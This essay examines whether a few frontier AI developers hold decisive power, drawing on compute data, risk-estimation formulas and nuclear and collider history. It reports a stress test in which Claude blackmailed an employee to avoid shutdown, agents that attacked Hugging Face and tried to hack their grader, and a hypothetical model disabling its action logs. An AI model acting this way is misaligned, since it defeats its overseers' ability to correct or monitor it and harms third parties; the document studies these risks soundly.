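# The power of a few AI developers to decide for everyone: the argument from human error and competitive haste

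## The argument and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Their managers decide how fast the most capable systems get built, what those systems do inside the company, and when outsiders may use them. Some critics, including people who work at these companies, think this arrangement is dangerous even if every manager means well. They argue that experts make mistakes, that competition leaves them little time to catch those mistakes, and that a mistake with a powerful enough model could harm everyone and be irreversible by the time anyone noticed.

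Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has conceded part of this. In a November 2025 television interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions. He answered "No one" when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. The first main stage of training, pretraining, uses huge amounts of text and other data, and later stages shape how the model responds and acts. Because engineers do not write the behaviour line by line, they discover much of what a model can do only by testing it after training.

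Someone must first decide to start a training run. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed one (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes the length of the delay ("at least six weeks, from November to January") and objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Whatever its motive for the delay, Anthropic set both the original date and the new one.

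Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at leading companies. A company may therefore be using a model the public hasn't heard of to help build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

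Developers can test a model before, during or after internal deployment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests each new version of the company's Claude models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological and nuclear weapons. In one stress test, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that someone was about to shut the system down, and that the only employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic says that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after changes. Someone must still judge whether the behaviour in such a test would carry over to real use, and decide whether to delay the model. At the time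 of the CBS report, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to carry out safety tests.

Releasing a model usually means giving customers access to it while it runs on computers the developer controls or rents. The developer can then monitor use, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and no one can recall it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological research capabilities because it hopes to save lives. Other groups may think the danger outweighs the benefit, but the least cautious group decides for all of them. If someone then develops a bioweapon, it is too late to undo the release.

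### Decisive power and competitive haste

Decisive power is the ability to make, without anyone else's consent, a decision that affects everyone and that others cannot undo in time. Most of a developer's decisions fall well short of this. A clumsy chatbot update may annoy millions of people, but the company can restore the old version the next day. Publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would meet every part of the definition.

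Harder cases depend on the words "in time". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess, and Amodei's company sells AI agents. Engineers might eventually clean up such a network, but much of the damage would already have happened.

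The argument from error and haste could hold even if every extinction scenario proved unrealistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three extreme endpoints: the death of all humans, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be none of these, but it would be irreversible for the dead, and almost none of them would have agreed to the risk.

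Competitive haste means taking less time or care than one would choose if no rival could get ahead. Speed alone does not prove it, because a developer can hurry for other reasons. One reason Amodei gives for wanting AI soon is that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. A developer who hurried for that reason would hurry just as much without competitors, so his haste, even if mistaken, would not be competitive. Evidence of competitive haste is nearly always indirect, because nobody can observe the same company without its rivals.

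OpenAI described haste in this strict sense in its charter, an early statement of its principles. The company worried that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. That promise makes sense as a remedy only if developers lack time for precautions because of rivalry rather than impatience.

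### The premises

With these terms the argument takes the following form.

1. A few people take decisions whose worst outcomes would fall on everyone.
2. Those people err at a rate that matters.
3. Competition raises that rate, and it raises the risk they are willing to accept.
4. Outside checks or common limits could reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: the decisions should not rest with those few people alone.

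Premise 1 is empirical, and events in 2026 complicated it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So managers do not always have the final say on release. As Fortune describes them, both interventions affected access to finished models but not the decision to train them. The other half of the premise, about worst outcomes, is a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves caution that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

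Premise 2 combines a fact with a judgement. One can try to count how often developers err, but whether the rate "matters" depends on the stakes and the number of decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that each major decision carries a 1% chance of a grave mistake that nobody catches, and that the industry makes 50 such decisions. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. That would be an excellent record for a photo app but intolerable for decisions that might start a pandemic. Measurement alone cannot determine where the limit should lie between these cases.

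Premise 3 covers two different effects, both empirical. A hurried team overlooks things it would otherwise have found, and a team that fears losing may see the danger clearly and go ahead anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the second effect with military leaders who accept a 10% chance of catastrophe because they believe that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. Nobody in that example has miscalculated, so better testing would not help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises a further possibility, that market pressure will drive companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents once those agents can do it.

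Rivalry might make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits and customers favour responsible companies, and other companies copy the practices that attracted them. He adds that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". If he is right that the race to the top is stronger, premise 3 fails. But his theory also justifies his own company's existence, so it needs better support than his testimony.

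Most of the political disagreement is about premise 4. Evidence can show whether an auditor would catch mistakes, but it can't settle which drawbacks are acceptable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), thinks the drawbacks of a pause are too great because China would not pause, and if it pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". His objection is strongest against limits that slow only American companies, and weaker against a review of test results that delays a launch by a week. Limits and reviews could also delay medicines, and a clumsy or captured regulator might make worse decisions than the companies would have made.

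Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also needs a principle about what people ought to do. It could be that people should arrange dangerous decisions to reduce expected harm when this doesn't impose an unreasonable burden. Or it could be that those who bear a grave risk are entitled to a say in it. Anyone who accepts this entitlement can reach the conclusion almost directly from premise 1, and would object to a handful of people deciding for everyone even if they never made a mistake. The argument from error needs only the weaker principle about expected harm. It therefore depends on premise 4, because that principle gives no reason to adopt outside checks that would not work.

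Premise 3 is less essential than its prominence in public debate suggests. A developer with no rivals could still overlook a fatal flaw, and premises 1, 2 and 4 would still support a check on its decisions. Competition adds a reason to doubt that companies can fix the problem separately by each resolving to be more careful.

### How it differs from neighbouring concerns

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the causes of AI catastrophe into four kinds: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational failure (accidental) and rogue AI (internal to the system). The argument from error and haste combines the structural and accidental causes. In public discussion, people often confuse it with three other worries about powerful AI companies.

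One danger is that someone seizes power deliberately. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of secret loyalties, in which company leaders build AI systems that appear to behave as intended but covertly serve a small group, and governments and armies then adopt them. The danger in such a case comes from what the leaders want, so leaders of good character would remove it, but good character does much less to prevent error. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei had said power in the industry became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". If so, the problem of error arose without anyone having to plan the concentration.

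A second worry is that AI systems escape human control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes agents that went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The immediate hazard in this case is the system's behaviour, while the argument from error concerns the people who had chosen the training, the safeguards and the test conditions.

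Ordinary market dominance is the most familiar of the three. Hadshar's article describes a fictional merger between two companies, Apex and Paradox, that would together control 60% of the computing power for US AI systems. The merger is a step in a story about political power, but even if nobody sought such power, a competition authority would have reason to examine the merger for its possible effects on prices, choice and innovation. The usual remedy for market dominance is more competition, but Premise 3 implies that this could increase haste and so might make errors more likely.

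Suppose a developer's staff run several hundred tests on a new model. In one, the model switches off the software that records its actions, because the recording slows its task. The staff enter the result in a long spreadsheet. A rival then announces a launch date, and the managers bring their own review forward by a week. The person who would normally read every line of the spreadsheet reads only the summary, and the company releases the model.

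A few people made that decision, one of them erred, and somebody might have noticed the mistake during the lost week. An outside reviewer with access to the spreadsheet could also have caught it. Nobody was trying to seize power, and the managers have no more authority after the release than they had before. The mistake did not depend on market share either. A company with 3% of the market could have made it, and splitting a larger company in two would not have shown the result to someone who would have noticed the problem.

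The release could nonetheless lead to loss of control. Customers give the model access to their own computers, and on some of them it disables the records, as it did in the test. By the time anyone notices, it may be working unobserved in thousands of places. The developer could still shut off access if it hosted the model and no copy was running elsewhere, but not if it had published the weights. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a chain needs its own evidence, and the missed test result is only the first step.

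### Where the argument came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, provided the theoretical core by modelling teams that skimp on safety to finish first. Ten years later Hendrycks and colleagues combined haste and human error in one account, which covered both the race between companies and organisational accidents such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Employees made their own version of the argument in a letter reported by The Hill, in which 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described themselves as among the few people able to hold the companies accountable while government oversight was lacking. Amodei voiced his discomfort on television in 2025. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure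 not to unilaterally slow", which the blogger thezvi printed in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and in September Amodei called for slower gains in capability.

Support from company leaders is weak evidence that the premises are true, because the leaders have something to gain. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) observes that the regulation Amodei favours is the kind his company can afford. His company also has not obviously behaved as his warnings would suggest. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A company might do that because it does not believe its own warnings, or because it believes them but is afraid of falling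 behind.

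## Which decisions a few developers make for everyone

Premise 1 is about a few people deciding for everyone. Two parts of it can be measured, namely how many developers are at the frontier and how hard it would be for others to join them. The rest depends on which of the frontier developers' decisions amount to decisive power.

### How few, and how close together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers five companies at the frontier of computing power in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The commentator Michael Parekh, writing in *AI* on 26 November 2026, called the frontier "a two-horse race", with OpenAI and Anthropic level on model score. Two is probably too few because, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google's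 Gemini 4 Carbon led a widely used index of AI models that same month until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it.

Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

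These figures are for individual models, and companies stay in the lead for longer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times, but some of those changes were between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 and its o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days. Some changes also reflect tiny differences in score. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, a difference well within the margin of error.

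Developers of open-weight models are some months behind the leading developers. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models to find the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gap represents nearly seven months of progress.

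The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. But a lower-ranked model can still be good enough for most purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

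### What keeps others out

The highest barrier is compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run models. Epoch AI estimated how much each of the five companies used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
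| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

With a million of these chips, a company could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

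Capital is the second barrier, and it reinforces the first. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cycle in which compute enables better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. By Parekh's tally, OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed more than $1.6 trillion to compute. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a newcomer with enough money could still find chips, but it would be bidding in a tight market. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) includes a rough estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold.

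The need for skilled staff is a weaker barrier to new developers because staff can leave their employers. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, according to CBS News, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI. Anyone trying this now would need many billions of dollars as well as talented staff.

### Testing five decisions

Each decision must meet all three criteria in the definition of decisive power: consent, reach and irreversibility. Its effects need not be certain. A laboratory that releases a virus with a one in ten chance of spreading has imposed a risk on everyone, even if the virus dies out.

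**Publishing a model's weights** passes if the model is dangerous enough and nothing equally dangerous is already public. Most published models meet neither condition. Because of the lag in Epoch's data, the company that makes the irreversible decision may not be the one that first reached the dangerous capability. Suppose a closed developer trains a model in January that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and puts strong safeguards around it. If the lag holds, an open-weight developer could have a comparable model by the summer and could publish it whatever the first company thought. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's 2026 data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, none of which is among the five in the table. They might choose not to publish. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen4-Max closed, according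 to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

**Letting a model do AI research inside the company** does not pass at present. Outsiders have no say in it and may not know it is happening, but the immediate effects stay inside the company, which can stop the work. CBS News reported in late 2025 that Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's computer code, and such code can be checked and replaced. The answer would change if a model sped up research so much that no rival could catch up, or if it introduced a hidden flaw into its successors that later spread to customers. Secrecy would then matter a great deal, because outsiders cannot reverse a decision they don't know about.

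**Training agents with access to the internet** comes closer to being a decision made for everyone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had never agreed to take part in the test. That harm did not reach everyone, but more skilled agents could do more damage. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. An agent that skilled, with an open internet connection, might compromise millions of computers before engineers could repair them. So training agents this way will become a decision made for everyone once they are capable enough. If Amodei's guess about botnets is right, that could happen within a year.

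**Choosing a model's values** has the widest immediate reach. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, so a change in how its models discuss war or abortion could affect an eighth of humanity within days. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell tries to teach Claude ethics and good character, according to CBS News. Marciniak thinks private power threatens people's rights most when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. Training in values is opaque, but providers are not hard to replace when three American companies launch flagship models within ten days, as TecAdmin reports. Users can switch, and the developer can retrain the model. This choice therefore doesn't meet all of Marciniak's conditions, although a small shift in opinion spread over a billion conversations would be hard to detect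 and harder to trace.

**Changing a price** is clearly not a decision made for everyone. Before Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) in November 2026, customers who disliked the old price could go elsewhere. Even a commercial decision with huge effects may not be made for everyone. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that an Anthropic product with plug-ins for sales and finance triggered a trillion-dollar sell-off in software shares. Those losses came about through the choices of thousands of investors, who could buy the shares back.

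Premise 1 is therefore true of fewer decisions than its supporters often imply. It applies best to a few technical decisions, some of which the public may never hear about, and hardly at all to widely reported launches and price cuts.

### Can a group hold a power that none of its members has?

When the lead lasts only weeks, no single developer has much control over the pace of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 on Epoch's index when OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.00, 47 days later. If OpenAI had shut down that spring, the world would have waited about seven weeks for a model of similar ability.

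The result is different if every closed developer shuts down. The best open-weight model in Epoch's June data, GLM-5.2, scored 152.72, slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro the previous November, so the world would have lost about seven months of progress. Both calculations are crude because they assume that the remaining companies would have carried on as before, but they illustrate how a group of developers can control the pace even though no single member controls it.

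If AI developers cannot coordinate, none of them can choose slower progress, and "power" may be the wrong word for what they have. The public still bears the consequences, but has no one to hold responsible for them. The employees who complained in July of pressure "not to unilaterally slow" were describing this situation.

Short leads weaken the premise even less when the worry is a single harmful act. Any company with a capable enough model could publish dangerous weights or lose control of its agents, even if it isn't in the lead, and several companies may have such a model at the same time.

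Recursive self-improvement could also make leads much longer. Suppose a company is seven weeks ahead of its rival when its models double the speed of its research. Over the next year it will make two years' progress at the rival's pace, so its lead will grow from seven weeks to 59. A company that far ahead might make decisions that no competitor could match or counter.

The public data show little sign of one company pulling far ahead. The frontier has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, and as of June 2026 no model since GPT-4 had led for 100 days. But an index of released models would miss a lead that a company kept to itself. Parekh writes that insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic "live in the future", with unreleased models and far more compute than anyone else. The supply of chips may make it harder for one company to pull away. If the leading companies come to use most of the world's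 AI chips, Epoch AI expects their compute to grow only about as fast as the total supply.

### Slow adoption and outside vetoes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that decisions inside AI companies matter so much. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and people and institutions adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their habits, rules and training. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to use it. On this view, thousands of hospitals, banks and schools will decide what AI does to society, and they will have time to correct mistakes.

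Recent events partly support this view. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. Consumers have adopted AI faster than institutions have. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it now has around a billion users.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for jobs, productivity and the slow influence of a model's values, but much weaker for attacks and accidents. Some of the worst outcomes can happen to people who never adopted the system that caused them. Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that attacked it, and someone who catches an engineered disease need never have used a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders will use AI too. If Firefox's engineers repair the 81 flaws before an attacker finds them, GPT-6 Cyber will have made the browser safer. That answer depends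 on who gets the model first, which OpenAI decides for now.

Governments can also overrule developers, as the US government did with its export controls in 2026. But a government that acts only when a model is released has no control over earlier decisions, such as letting a model do research or giving agents internet access during training.

Compute suppliers could act earlier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for compute, Epoch AI notes, so a supplier could in principle halt a training run by cutting off its customer. But Google and Meta are frontier developers too, so they would have to stop their own training. The other owners earn money from the training they would be stopping. SpaceX rents computing capacity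 to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business. Including suppliers adds only a few companies to the group of decision-makers.

### The argument from consent

The claim that people who bear a grave risk are entitled to a say in it is about whether developers have the authority to decide, not whether they will make mistakes. Amodei was admitting that he lacked this authority when he said that no one had elected him or Altman. Angelo reports that Amodei also said in a podcast interview that there is "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies. A board that could overrule him would not answer the objection about authority, since nobody elected the board either.

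António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a broader complaint at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Daily Maverick, he said that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires" or decided by a few countries. Even if an American law took decisions away from the billionaires, most of the people exposed to the risk would have had no vote on that law.

In the same article, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris also claims that top AI leaders put the chance of human extinction at 20% and are willing to take the bet. That claim is second-hand, and Harris doesn't name the leaders. The argument from consent does not depend on a figure that high, because even a much smaller chance of killing everyone would be a grave risk.

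An obvious reply, which Sidley himself sets out, is that few technologies were ever put to a vote. Companies built electricity grids, cars and the internet without a referendum, and people decided whether to buy what was on offer. Sidley also concedes that he has no idea what question would go on an AI ballot. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be worse still, because one refusal could block a vaccine.

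But people who buy a product consent only for themselves. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with cars, and legislatures eventually imposed speed limits and driving tests on their behalf. This history supports letting a technology begin without a vote, then bringing it under public control once its harms become clear. That approach has worked tolerably well for harms that occur one at a time. It protects people much less from a decision that nobody can reverse, so the public would need a say before anyone makes it.

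Opinion polls offer some evidence of what people would say. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. About 58% chose "not far enough". This suggests that the public wants more control, but the question did not mention catastrophic risks or the drawbacks of slower progress, and the answers are now two years old. People can also want stricter rules but be content to let companies decide when to train a model.

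Elected representatives might consent on the public's behalf, but AI companies try to influence them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed Anthropic's public warning about an AI-powered cyberattack as a bid for "regulatory capture", which he thought would drive open-source models out of existence. Even if he was wrong about Anthropic's motive, a law passed in the public's name can favour the companies that helped to shape it.

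Marciniak, a critic of concentration in AI, accepts that concentration does not by itself violate anyone's rights. It becomes a problem when people depend on a company they cannot question or replace. The demand for consent is therefore most reasonable for decisions that pass the test of decisive power. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices can switch to Gemini, but refusing to use a model does not protect anyone from a pandemic started with its help.

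## Why careful experts still make grave mistakes

Before a developer makes a decision that could harm everyone, its staff will normally have studied the danger and concluded that it is small. Premise 2 implies that such conclusions are wrong often enough to matter. One argument for the premise is that the chance of a mistake in the experts' reasoning can be much larger than the risk they calculated.

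### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Experts who calculate a risk supply only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The public faces P(X), which includes the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

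Suppose a safety team calculates that a new model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that 1% of arguments that look as good as the team's contain a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1%. The total risk is the sum of 0.99 × 0.000001 (just under one in a million) if the argument is sound and 0.01 × 0.01 (one in ten thousand) if it is flawed. That is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times what the team calculated. If the team added safeguards that cut its own estimate to one in a billion, but did nothing about possible flaws in the argument, the total would hardly change.

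A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors. None of these rates comes from AI safety work, so they give only a rough idea of how often careful people make mistakes.

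Experts can make mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time did not include heating by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

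The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that chance were one in a million in the example, the flaw would make no difference.

Extra uncertainty could mean that the risk is lower than the experts think, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. An estimate of 10% could move either way, and a small chance of a flaw would barely change it. The formula therefore matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The formula adds little for anyone who accepts those probabilities, but it is a good reason to distrust a company that puts the risk from its next model at one in a million.

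This reasoning doesn't rule out every action. No argument can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The risks of releasing and withholding a model that can help design pathogens don't cancel out, because there is a plausible way for its release to cause a pandemic.

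### Colliders and the end of the Earth

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano had answered this fear with three arguments. First, several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate immediately. Second, a stable black hole could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which is unlikely. Third, even a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed stars astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approved of this method because if one argument is mistaken, the others can still hold.

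They still did not think it was enough, partly because of what had happened at an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York. A key part of its safety report used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

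The argument turned out to have a flaw. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and the physicists were reassured that these had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if such a collision had destroyed our planet, nobody would be here to observe it, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By then the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger.

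Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), then the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in ten thousand such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

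Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. The collider has since run without causing a disaster, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because someone who feared a one in a thousand chance of disaster would also have expected it to run safely.

### Trinity and Castle Bravo

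In 1942, physicists at Berkeley were discussing how to build an atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to keep the reaction going, it might burn the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Emil Konopinski and other physicists made fuller calculations and found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

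Their conclusion had a large margin for error. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan reproduces, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained fell to about 1.6 at its most dangerous point. An error of a factor of two could have wiped out that margin, but only at many tens of billions of degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to about one million degrees. As a separate check, he had the fact that the same elements exist in stars at 20 million degrees and do not explode. He still thought any improved bomb would need its own detailed examination before a test. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the work from first principles, and it reached essentially the same answer.

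Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders were willing to accept. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

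Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

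Bethe may have overstated how certain people felt at the time. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the worries of 1945. Time quoted Bethe telling senators that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", which is weaker than calling it impossible. Bethe also said that Compton, who supposedly set the limit, had never seen the calculations. The physicists were right, but hardly anyone outside the project could have known, because their report remained secret until 1973.

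Scientists from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They expected 4 to 8 megatons (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but the bomb yielded 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from that April with slightly different figures, 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 released. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

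Ord and colleagues classify the Bravo nuclear test as a failure of the model. The designers understood the nuclear physics, but they left out a reaction of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel. That reaction supplied most of the energy. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

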